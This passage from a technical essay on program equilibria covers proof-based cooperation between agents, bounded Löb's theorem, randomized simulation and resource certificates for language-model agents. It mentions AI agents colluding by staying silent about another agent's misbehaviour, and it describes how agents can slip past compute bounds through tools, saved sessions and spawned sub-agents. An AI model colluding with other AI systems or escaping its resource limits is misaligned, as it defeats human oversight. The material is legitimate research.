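The reason is easier to follow without the limit k. Barasz and colleagues call the unlimited version FairBot. It cooperates if there is a proof, of any length, that its opponent cooperates. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy". From FairBot's code, we can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem (1955), a proof system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. So P is provable, and FairBot cooperates with its copy.

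By Löb's theorem, a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only if it can also prove P. A system that proved this conditional for Goldbach's conjecture, for example, would also prove the conjecture. FairBot is unusual because its code makes the conditional true by having it cooperate whenever a proof of cooperation exists.

### Modal agents

FairBot belongs to a restricted class that Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*. A modal agent's move depends only on which statements about its opponent's moves are provable. Those moves can be against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents.

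Another member of the class, PrudentBot, also defects against opponents that cooperate unconditionally. It cooperates if two proofs exist. The first, in Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for whole numbers), shows that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. The second, in a slightly stronger system that adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, shows that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

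An algorithm can work out what any two modal agents will do. It uses Kripke semantics, a standard tool of provability logic, and calculates the agents' moves in stages. At each stage, "X is provable" counts as true if X was true at every earlier stage. At stage 0 there are no earlier stages, so every such claim counts as true. For claims about the stronger system, we ignore stage 0. After finitely many stages the moves stop changing, and these are the moves the agents actually make.

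| Stage | FairBot, FairBot | FairBot, DefectBot | PrudentBot, CooperateBot | PrudentBot, FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| 1 | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | C, C | D, D | D, C | C, C |
| 3 and later | C, C | D, D | D, C | C, C |

In the second column, FairBot cooperates at stage 0 because "DefectBot provably cooperates" counts as true there. DefectBot defects at stage 0, so the claim is false from stage 1 on and FairBot defects. PrudentBot starts defecting against CooperateBot one stage later than this, because the test against DefectBot ignores stage 0.

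Modal agents respond only to behaviour, so they treat two programs alike if those programs provably make the same moves. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can treat such programs differently when their text differs.

This class avoids the undecidability of arbitrary programs, but its members search for proofs of any length. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement is provable, so FairBot as defined is a logical formula, not a runnable program. Barasz and colleagues call their move from programs to formulas a "bait-and-switch" and justify it by citing versions of Löb's theorem with limits on proof length. But in 2022, Critch and colleagues thought it unclear whether existing results covered every modal agent, and they listed a bounded version of PrudentBot as an open problem.

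### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem that applies to DupocBot. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length. Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then there is a threshold such that the system proves that p(k) is true for every k above it.

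The proof system must be able to describe every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols, and use abbreviations. If a proof of n characters exists, the system can prove that it exists in at most E(n) characters. The function f must grow fast enough that f(k) eventually exceeds E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in systems designed for easy checking, in which case it is enough for f to grow faster than log k.

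For DupocBot, p(k) is "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy" and f(k) is simply k. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Choose a limit g(k) that grows faster than log k but much more slowly than k, such as √k. With the same trick that lets a program contain its own code, construct a statement ψ(k): "If ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy."
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof that short. We can then also prove, in at most E(g(k)) characters, that this proof exists. Putting the two together proves that DupocBot(k) cooperates.
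3. The combined proof has about g(k) + E(g(k)) characters, plus a multiple of log k. For large k this is less than k, so DupocBot's search succeeds and it does cooperate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, DupocBot(k) cooperates. But this is exactly the statement ψ(k). We have therefore proved ψ(k) for all large k, in one general proof of some fixed length N.
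5. Applying the general proof to a particular k takes about 2N + log k characters. For large k this is less than g(k), so ψ(k) has a short enough proof and DupocBot(k) cooperates.

The proof uses only the fact that DupocBot cooperates if there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates, so it does not have to trace one agent's search inside the other's. Two agents with equal budgets can therefore predict each other, even though they cannot both simulate each other to completion.

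Critch proves that a threshold exists without calculating it. As an example, suppose N is 10,000 and g(k) is √k. Step 5 then requires √k to be a little over 20,000, so k must be at least about 400 million. Above the threshold, the budget grows much faster than the proof. Raising k from a million to a billion makes the budget a thousand times larger but adds only ten binary digits each time the proof mentions k. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues re-derived DupocBot's cooperation with itself for one fully specified proof system and formalised their results in Lean.

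### Agents with different code

DupocBot also cooperates with many agents that are not copies of it, but then its proof budget has to grow with the length of the opponent's code. Critch considers agents that cooperate whenever a proof of their opponent's cooperation exists with at most k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. If

G(ℓ) > 6 f(2^ℓ),

any two such agents cooperate once their values of k are large enough. Here f must grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c, but more slowly than k.

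The term 2^ℓ appears because code of length ℓ can contain a number as large as about 2^ℓ. The opponent's code contains its own k, and a proof about the opponent has to include that number. If E(n) is proportional to n, f(k) can be, for example, (log₂ k)^1.1. This makes G(ℓ) slightly more than 6ℓ^1.1, so the budget has to grow only a little faster than the opponent's code. The extra budget is then about 151,000 characters for an opponent with 10,000 characters of code, and about 24 million for one with a million.

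The two agents may be written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues point out that they may even use different proof systems, provided that the systems have enough in common to carry out the argument.

### Finding the proof in practice

Finding a proof by trying every possible text is infeasible even for proofs of modest length. In the 2010 LessWrong discussion *AI cooperation in practice*, the original poster guessed that the proof for two such agents would have a length of about 10,000, which would mean trying around 2^10,000 candidates. One commenter estimated that a home computer could manage a length of 50, a worldwide network of computers 100, and a computer the size of the universe 500.

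The theorem doesn't depend on the order in which the agents try candidate proofs. Critch and colleagues point out that if the right proof comes first, both agents finish in a tiny fraction of a second. The result therefore matters even if nobody runs the full search, because it shows that a proof exists, which a person or a better search method can then look for.

It is harder to make DupocBot fast against an opponent that defects, because there is no proof to find and it has to check every candidate before it defects. Its certified bound is exponential in k. If its owner stops the search early, DupocBot may miss a proof of k characters, so step 3 of the argument fails.

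### Handing over the proof

A commenter in the same discussion suggested that the agents could give each other their proofs, so that each only has to check one and neither has to search. The poster asked how an agent could quickly prove a theorem about an opponent whose code it had not yet seen. The answer was to prove something about one's own agent only:

```
def Member(opp_source, opp_proof):
    if V(opp_source, opp_proof):
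        return C
    else:
        return D
```

`V(code, proof)` is true if the certificate `proof` shows that the program `code` outputs C whenever the code and proof it receives pass V. The quine trick allows V's definition to refer to itself. Member's certificate is very short because the required fact is obvious from Member's first two lines.

Suppose Member meets an agent B, and both have valid certificates. B's certificate proves that B cooperates with every agent whose certificate passes V. Member's certificate passes, so B cooperates with Member, and Member cooperates with B for the same reason. An agent that defects against certified opponents can't have a valid certificate, because the certificate would have to prove the false claim that the agent cooperates with them.

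This is proof-carrying code with cooperation as the policy. Like the kernel's designer, the owners publish a rule in advance, and each supplier proves that its program follows the rule but can otherwise write the program however it likes. This approach also avoids the circular running-time bounds of agents that run each other. Member's running time depends on the length of its opponent's certificate, so Member can have a fixed time limit if it rejects certificates above a certain length.

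The poster objected that people could define V in many ways, and that agents with different versions might not cooperate. The commenter agreed that this was "quining cooperation all over again" and that the agents would also need compatible proof systems. The proposal is still less fragile than CliqueBot, because only the test has to match, not the whole program. But owners who have never communicated have no reason to choose the same test.

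An agent can also keep DupocBot's full search but check a proof supplied by the opponent first. If the agent accepts only proofs of at most k characters, the supplied proof can save time but cannot change the move, so Critch's theorem still applies and the owners don't need a common test. But somebody has to write a proof about this particular pair of agents, and if no valid proof arrives, the agent must still run the exponential search.

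### Simulation that stops at random

Both proof-based methods require proving things about code, which Cooper and colleagues note may be difficult or impossible when the opponent is a large neural network. It is easy to run such an opponent instead, but if two agents each run the other, neither finishes.

Caspar Oesterheld's solution, from 2019, is to let the agent occasionally cooperate without looking. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes the agent as follows, in Python-like notation:

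```
def Grounded(opp_source):
    if random() < ε:
        return C
    return run(opp_source, Grounded.source)
```

If two of these agents meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Eventually one of the calls outputs C without running anything. The call before it copies this move, and so does each earlier call, so both agents always cooperate.

With ε = 0.05, each call leads to another with probability 0.95. The expected number of calls, including the first, is

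1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/0.05 = 20.

An agent therefore runs 19 simulations on average before it moves, and half the time the chain has no more than 14 calls. The chain exceeds 100 calls with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and exceeds 200 about once in 28,500 games.

The earlier argument against mutual simulation doesn't apply here, because the simulated opponent makes its own random choices. Its run can be much shorter than the real opponent's.

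However, the calls must not slow each other down much. If each agent runs the next inside an interpreter that takes c steps for every simulated step, the call at depth n takes c^n times as long as the first. The expected total is finite only if 0.95c is less than 1, so each level can be at most about 5% slower than the one above. The agents can avoid this slowdown by passing each call to one shared interpreter instead of nesting interpreters.

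The choice of ε is a compromise between speed and safety:

| ε | Average number of calls | Grounded's average score against DefectBot | DefectBot's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | -0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 20 | -0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 2 | -0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | -0.67 | 2 |

A cooperating opponent scores 2, so defecting is no better as long as ε is at most 2/3. Oesterheld gives the same limit. Unlike DupocBot, this agent cooperates with a defector with probability ε.

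Oesterheld also proved that the agent cooperates with DupocBot, ignoring limits on proof length. The agent either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot, so it cooperates if DupocBot does. DupocBot cooperates if it can prove that the agent will. It follows that if the agent's cooperation is provable, the agent cooperates. By Löb's theorem, its cooperation is therefore provable, so both cooperate. In practice, the agent would usually have to run DupocBot's proof search, so it would take at least as long as that search.

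### A price on computation

Lance Fortnow's 2009 paper *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* shrinks payoffs with the computation time used, instead of limiting computation. If every step multiplied payoffs by 0.999999, for example, a payoff of 2 would be worth 1.998 after a thousand steps, about 0.74 after a million and almost nothing after 20 million. An owner would then have no use for a search through 2^10,000 candidates, and might prefer a larger ε to a longer chain of simulations. Discounting works badly with negative payoffs, since an agent about to score -1 would gain by wasting time. According to Critch, Fortnow's agents are about as fragile as CliqueBot, because they too depend on programs being equal.

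### Three or more players

When Oesterheld's agent has two opponents to simulate and ε = 0.05, each call starts 1.9 further calls on average, so the calls multiply. Cooper and colleagues show that the probability of ever finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5%.

One solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If this count, T, is 0, the program moves at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs on shortened versions of the list, which have smaller values of T, and chooses its move in response to theirs. The simulations can therefore be at most T levels deep. A simulated program cannot detect that it is in a simulation, because nothing in its list shows that numbers were removed.

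With ε = 0.05, T is 19 on average. If three programs repeat every simulation each time they need it, they make 4^19 (about 275 billion) runs when T = 19. Only 57 of these are different, so storing the results makes the method practical. Cooper and colleagues prove that without stored results, the expected running time is infinite for small ε. They also prove that storing results makes it polynomial in 1/ε if the strategies themselves run in polynomial time.

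With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain every achievable set of payoffs that gives each player more than the others can hold it down to. Without them, the programs cannot sustain some cooperative outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects can get 14, and the best way to prevent this is for both of the others to hire a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9. If the other two make their random choices separately, one may notice the defection while the other does not, and a single lawyer achieves nothing. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs that learn about each other only through simulation cannot sustain full cooperation in this example.

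Simulating an opponent more than once can help. In another example, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who then has $6 and either keeps it all or returns $4. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulated player 2 is fair. A player 2 that is greedy a quarter of the time then averages $2.25, more than the $2 it would get by always being fair. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, the same player 2 averages only about $1.69, and any other chance of being greedy also brings its average below $2.

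### What each method requires of the opponent's bound

The methods differ in how much an agent has to know about its opponent's running time:

| Method | What the agent must know about the opponent's bound | The agent's own running time |
|---|---|---|
| Run the opponent to the end | A number T within which it stops | Up to about cT steps |
| Compare code (CliqueBot) | Nothing | Proportional to the length of the code |
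| Search for a proof (DupocBot) | No number of steps, but the proof budget must grow with the opponent's code | Exponential in the proof budget |
| Check a supplied proof (Member) | No number of steps, but both sides must accept certificates of the necessary length | Depends on the length of the certificate |
| Simulate with random stopping | That the opponent stops if the runs it starts stop | 1/ε calls on average, with no fixed maximum |

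A proof that the opponent outputs C also proves that it stops, so DupocBot and Member don't need a separate certificate of termination. Oesterheld's agent stops with probability 1 against a copy of itself, but no bound T on its running time is certain to hold. Its owner can add a counter that makes it defect after 100 calls. The agent then has a certified bound if each call has one, but two such agents will each defect by accident in about 0.6% of games.

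A comment on *A failed solution to open-source game theory* suggests giving each agent an allowance of steps, part of which it passes on to its simulations. The simulations would be guaranteed to end, but the size of the allowance could reveal whether a call is real or simulated. An opponent could defect when it has the full allowance and cooperate when it has less.

The post tries to avoid nested simulations. Its agent edits a copy of the opponent's code so that every call for the agent's own move returns C, then checks whether the edited program can still defect. Oesterheld's agent passes this test, since after the edit it can only return C. But the method fails against a copy of itself, because the copy never makes such a call and there is nothing to replace.

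The test also fails against BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second, copies its move, and defects if time runs out. BudgetBot passes the test because the edited version has nothing slow left to run. In the real game, the testing agent then cooperates, but if it takes longer than a second, BudgetBot defects. A certificate that the testing agent always finishes within BudgetBot's limit would rule this out, provided the limit is measured in steps, not seconds.

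## What can bounded agents not prove about each other?

DupocBot cooperates with its copy because each copy's search for a proof succeeds, and a bounded form of Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists. Other agents act because a search has failed. One example is CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which Critch and colleagues studied alongside DupocBot.

```
def CupodBot_k(opp_source):
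    if proof_search(k, "opp defects against CupodBot_k"):
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

CupodBot defects only when it has a proof that its opponent will defect, so it never exploits a cooperator. Two copies of it still defect against each other once k is large enough, even though its rule looks friendlier than DupocBot's. The argument is the same as for DupocBot, with cooperation and defection swapped.

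To predict that CupodBot will cooperate, an opponent has to prove that CupodBot's search will find nothing. Duclaux and colleagues showed in November 2026 that this proof may exceed the opponent's own budget.

### The proof system

Their system consists of Peano arithmetic, two extra symbols, one for each move, and an axiom that one of these symbols equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Programs and proofs are coded as numbers, so the system can express claims about them. Writing a budget k takes about log k symbols.

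The Lean formalisation has about 159,000 lines, with some 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. To trust the results, a reader has to trust ten definitions, an existing library of formal logic, and Lean itself.

About 96,000 of the lines establish that if a proof of n symbols exists, the system can prove that it exists, and that the length of this second proof is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the length was proportional to n. The weaker bound still guarantees that DupocBot cooperates with its copy, but only for enormous budgets. In the earlier example, where the general proof had 10,000 characters, the threshold for k was about 400 million. If confirming a proof of n characters takes n^16 characters,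 g(k) can be at most about k^(1/16), and the threshold rises to around 10^69.

Cooperation may begin at a far smaller k than the proof guarantees. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem and suggests starting by tabulating the smallest k at which two particular agents cooperate in a weak proof system.

### Eight programs

The main comparison includes four programs that run their opponent against some simple program:

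- TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move.
- DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent does.
- OBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against opponents that cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with any other opponent that cooperates with CooperateBot or with MirrorBot, a program that runs its opponent and copies it.

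This table gives the move of the program on the left against the program at the top, when all budgets equal the same large k:

| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| **DefectBot** | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **TitForTatBot** | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | C |
| **DBot** | D | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
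| **OBot** | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **EBot** | D | D | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| **DupocBot** | C | D | C | ? | D | ? | C | D |
| **CupodBot** | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D |

A larger version with twelve programs has 78 pairs. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome of 69 and showed that the other nine depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs.

Machines can already write many of these proofs. Most of the same researchers wrote *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper at an ICML workshop earlier in 2026. It formalised nine programs, which form 45 pairs, and included handwritten proofs of the outcomes. An automated pipeline then took plain-language descriptions of the strategies and produced Lean proofs for 40 of the 45 pairs. People had already proved these outcomes, so the test shows that the pipeline can reproduce known results. In the later project,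 the researchers and an AI agent both produced proofs for the table.

### When a search finds nothing

It may seem that an agent that can search all proofs of up to k symbols should also be able to prove, in k symbols, that a search came up empty. The following program is a counterexample:

```
def AntiBot_k(opp_source):
    if proof_search(k, "AntiBot_k defects against AntiBot_k"):
        return C
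    else:
        return D
```

When AntiBot plays its copy, no proof of at most k symbols can show that AntiBot defects. AntiBot would find such a proof and cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects. The statement "AntiBot defects" is true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer. It does have a longer proof, which checks every text of up to k symbols and shows that none of them proves the statement.

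The argument in the last paragraph is much shorter than that, but the system can't simply repeat it, because the argument assumes that the system never proves anything false. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove even that it is free of contradictions, so a proof inside the system can't use that assumption.

AntiBot is a contrived program, but the same difficulty affects DupocBot when it meets CupodTrollBot:

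```
def CupodTrollBot_k(opp_source):
    if proof_search(k, "opp's code is identical to CupodBot_k's"):
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

DupocBot's code differs from CupodBot's, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate too if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, but that proof must show that a search with the same budget k fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof fits within k symbols. If it does, both agents score 2. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects and scores 3, and CupodTrollBot scores -1.

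If CupodTrollBot compared the two texts directly, it would still make the same moves, and a short proof would show that it cooperates with DupocBot. Both versions could carry a certified time bound. So how easily an opponent can prove what an agent will do depends on how its owner wrote it, even among agents that behave identically and are certain to stop.

The question marks in the table arise in the same way. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. DupocBot defects because it searches for a proof that DefectBot will cooperate and finds none. To prove that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot would have to prove that one of its own searches fails.

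### How long is a proof of consistency?

Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if the system had a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols, every proof search with budget k would succeed. A proof that even one such search fails is therefore almost a proof of Con(k). Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot's proof about CupodTrollBot fits into k symbols, the system can prove Con(k − O(log k)) in k + O(log² k) symbols.

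For any particular n, one can prove Con(n) by checking all possible proofs of up to n symbols, but Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, note that the number of candidates is exponential in n. Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether much shorter proofs exist. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reviews what logicians have found since:

- Every proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0 that depends on the system. Friedman proved this.
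- In Peano arithmetic and many other systems, a proof of polynomial length exists. Pudlák proved this in 1986.

The proof of the lower bound uses the sentence "This sentence has no proof of at most n symbols", which is similar to AntiBot. The sentence is true, so every proof of it has more than n symbols. But the system can derive it from a statement of the form Con(m) in a few steps, so the proof of Con(m) can't be very short. The bound is n^ε instead of n because these extra steps account for some of the proof's length.

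Gödel's theorem follows from this bound. If a system could prove with a single proof that Con(n) is true for every n, substituting a particular n would add only about log n symbols. For large n, the resulting proof of Con(n) would be shorter than n^ε, which the bound rules out.

To settle the outcome for DupocBot and CupodTrollBot, we would have to know whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols. The known bounds are too far apart to determine this. According to Pudlák, the shortest proof in some systems with a convenient extra rule has a length between a multiple of n/log² n and a multiple of n. Even those bounds are not precise enough here, because they leave the constant factor unspecified, and an agent with a budget of k can't use a proof of 2k symbols.

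A much larger budget should solve the problem. Since Con(k) has a proof of polynomial length, a DupocBot whose budget is a suitable polynomial in k should be able to prove that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates. But if two agents each need a proof that the other's search fails, they can't both have the larger budget. The same limit applies to two agents that each try to run the other to completion.

Even a polynomially larger budget may be too small if the opponent's proof system is stronger. Pudlák discusses the conjecture that a system S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(n) for any system T that can prove S consistent. Proving this conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, so a proof is unlikely soon. But polynomial length is enough for some stronger systems, and Freund and Pakhomov show this for an extension of Peano arithmetic that can't prove Peano arithmetic consistent.

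### PrudentBot on a budget

The same difficulty occurs without budgets, where it has a simple remedy. Before PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, it has to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which means proving that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove this, because it can't prove its own consistency, and if it were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. For this test, PrudentBot therefore uses the stronger system, which assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Barasz and colleagues point out that if it used Peano arithmetic instead, it would no longer cooperate even with itself.

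A proof that a bounded search fails doesn't require a stronger proof system, but it may be too long for an agent's budget. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of building a bounded PrudentBot, and gave both of its searches the budget k. PrudentBot cooperates with four of the 14 programs they tried, including DupocBot and its own copy, if proofs of failed searches fit within this budget, and otherwise defects against all 14. Barasz and colleagues expected bounded versions of their agents to behave like the originals "with the right parameters". Those parameters might include a much larger budget for the test against DefectBot, but then PrudentBot's other search, still limited to k symbols, would need a short proof that its opponent's longer search succeeds.

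### Swapping C and D

Critch and colleagues also left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. They conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. If the proof checker treats C and D alike, a symmetry argument supports this. Each program is the other with C and D swapped, so they should make opposite moves, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, which leaves only the conjectured outcome. But if the checker's rules made claims about C slightly easier to prove than claims about D, one program's search could succeed while the other's failed.

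Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by choosing the proof system to be symmetric:

1. The axiom about the two moves doesn't specify which of them is 0, and the system includes it in both orders. None of the other axioms mentions the moves.
2. If we swap the two symbols throughout a proof, every step is still valid. The result is a proof of the swapped statement, with exactly the same length.
3. DupocBot(k) searches for a proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates. The swapped statement is that DupocBot(k) defects, which is what CupodBot(k) tries to prove. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
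4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. This can't happen, because DupocBot would have proved something false. So both fail, DupocBot defects, and CupodBot cooperates.

Step 3 also requires a naming scheme for programs inside the system in which swapping the symbols turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's, and the researchers constructed one. The result holds for every k. It also shows that two more true statements, that CupodBot cooperates and that DupocBot defects, have no proof of at most k symbols, so the agents can't find them. The question is still open for proof systems without this symmetry.

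Löb's theorem also led to the correction of a claim about DIMCID(k), which defects if it finds a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had set an easy exercise to show that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, but for large k it defects against every program. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects is nearly a proof of the statement it searches for. This makes its defection self-fulfilling, like DupocBot's cooperation.

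### Which programs would owners choose?

Given the table of outcomes, the owners are playing an ordinary game when they choose their programs. With the payoffs used so far, Duclaux and colleagues found three kinds of equilibrium among the eight programs. In one kind, both agents always cooperate, and in another, both always defect. The third kind has only one equilibrium, in which each owner picks CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. Both agents then cooperate with probability 11/18, and each owner scores 1½ on average.

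In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both owners use DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. This follows from the payoffs in the table. Suppose an owner picks CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t and DupocBot otherwise. An opponent that switches to DefectBot scores 3c, and one that switches to OBot scores 2c + 3t. In equilibrium, neither score can exceed 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation, so c is at most 2/3 and c + t is at most 2/3 + 2/9 = 8/9.

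The researchers also simulated populations in which programs with above-average scores become more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. If the two open pairs turn out to cooperate, 95.9% of starting populations do. When the researchers instead added CupodTrollBot and a similar program that singles out DupocBot, 97.5% did. The simulations covered a handful of chosen programs, and the payoffs don't account for the computation DupocBot's exponential search requires.

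### Seeing only part of the opponent

Cooperation between agents can be bad for people. An AI agent that is supposed to report another's misbehaviour might "cooperate" by keeping quiet. With this in mind, Duclaux and colleagues asked how much agents must know about each other before they cooperate.

In this model, an agent receives a probability for each of the eight programs instead of reading its opponent's code. Programs similar to the actual opponent get higher probabilities. The agent works out which programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their total probability is at least α. A higher α makes it more cautious. Transparency, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes.

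For each level of caution, the table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium. One version of the model measures similarity by the programs' moves and the other by their code:

| Caution α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar moves | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Similar code | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

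Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. When α is 0.8 and similarity depends on moves, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 every simulated population cooperates fully. Below the thresholds, nearly all populations end in mutual defection, though in a few narrow ranges they cycle without settling. But the sharp thresholds depend on the open question about proof length. If proofs of failed searches do fit, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but cautious agents can also cooperate in some separate ranges of low transparency.

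An agent that relies on probabilities can also be exploited. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector when it can read its opponent's full code, but the version in this model may cooperate with one that resembles enough cooperative programs.

### Changes that the opponent can't detect

The content of the information matters as well as the amount. An owner has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program they submit and any move they prefer, there is a program that makes that move and gives the opponent exactly the same information. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both owners have undetectable deviations, the game between programs has the same pure equilibrium outcomes as the original game. (In a pure equilibrium, owners don't choose their programs at random.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

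Suppose two programs cooperate with each other, and one owner replaces its program with one that defects but that the opponent cannot tell apart from the original. The opponent receives the same information as before, so it still cooperates, and the owner scores 3 instead of 2. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium.

One such owner is enough to rule out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That owner's program must defect in any pure equilibrium, since switching to defection always gains a point. The other owner's best response is then to defect too.

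Suppose an agent learns only that its opponent has a valid certificate for T steps. CooperateBot and DefectBot both stop almost immediately, so both can have this certificate, and an owner can replace one with the other without any visible change. The theorem therefore applies, and the agents defect. A tighter time bound makes no difference, and neither does a bound on memory or lookahead that both programs satisfy.

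Information about an agent can support cooperation only if it depends on the agent's move. A certificate like Member's meets this condition because it proves that the agent cooperates with certified opponents. The agent's code also meets it, as long as the owner can't replace the program after the opponent has read it.

Testing an agent without reading its code has a similar weakness. The owner can submit a program that cooperates on every test input and defects on others. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests can deter this only if the agent can't distinguish them from the real game.

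## Can agents built on language models carry such certificates?

The agents in the earlier sections were short programs. An agent built on a language model has two parts: a neural network with billions of parameters, and an ordinary program, the harness, that runs the network. The harness passes text to the network, which returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The harness picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Nobody can reliably predict such an agent's choices from the parameters, but the time it takes to choose is easy to limit.

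### What a token limit guarantees

A typical language model carries out the same sequence of operations for every token, whatever the text is about. With N parameters, this takes about 2N arithmetic operations, plus some for comparing the token with all earlier ones. A model with 32 billion parameters therefore needs about 64 billion operations per token, apart from the comparisons. The harness can limit the number of tokens:

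```
def Agent(opp_source):
    text = prompt + opp_source
    for i in range(M):
        token = pick(model(text))
        if is_end(token):
            break
        text = text + token
    return move_in(text)     # D if the text contains no move
```

This works like the step counter, and the proof is just as short. With M = 10,000, this agent writes its answer in at most 640 trillion operations, not counting the comparisons. The context window, the longest text the model accepts, limits the comparisons too. Providers already impose such limits on the models they host. A limit becomes certified if the loop that enforces it is in the code that the opponent has checked.

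The proof depends on the network's size but not on its parameter values, so the owner can retrain the network without changing the proof. This also means the owner can replace an agent trained to cooperate with one trained to defect without changing the certificate, so the certificate alone cannot support cooperation.

### Where the bound leaks

The token limit covers only the network's own computation. Most agents also use tools. The harness recognises a request in the model's text, carries it out and appends the result. If a tool runs Python code, the model can request `while True: pass`, which takes only a few tokens to write but never finishes running. Each tool therefore needs its own limit. If each tool call takes at most T steps and the agent makes at most K calls, the tools add K × T steps to the bound.

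Files give an agent a less obvious way to exceed its resource bound. When its context window is full, the agent can save its notes, start a new session and continue from them. With unlimited storage and unlimited sessions, it could in principle carry out any computation, and predicting its behavior would again be undecidable in general, as it is for arbitrary programs. A certificate must therefore limit the number of sessions as well as the tokens in each.

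*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon built for such long-running work. Each agent keeps its state after a session ends, and messages or timers can wake it. An agent can also turn a procedure it keeps repeating into a program and add that program to its tools. The model then reasons once about the result, so a token count leaves out most of the work.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. If each agent has a limit of 10,000 tokens but may start two more agents with the same limit, there are about two million agents after 20 generations. L3M prevents this by having agents lend part of their own budget. For example, a first agent with 1,000 units that lends 400 to one agent and 300 to another keeps 300. The agents it started can lend only what they received. Eisenach and colleagues prove in Lean that the first agent's budget limits what all the agents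 below it can spend. The theorem covers one batch of loans, and they note that later loans and repayments need a further argument. A human can also grant more budget.

### What it costs to run the same model

If the opponent has a copy of the model, it can predict the agent by running it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives timings for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, on one graphics processor that rents for $2.50 an hour. Reading about 4,080 tokens and producing the first new one takes 1.30 seconds, and each further token takes 37.4 milliseconds. This gives the following estimates, ignoring the slowdown as the text gets longer:

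| Prediction | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 1,000 tokens | 39 seconds | 2.7 cents |
| One run of 10,000 tokens | 6 minutes 15 seconds | 26 cents |
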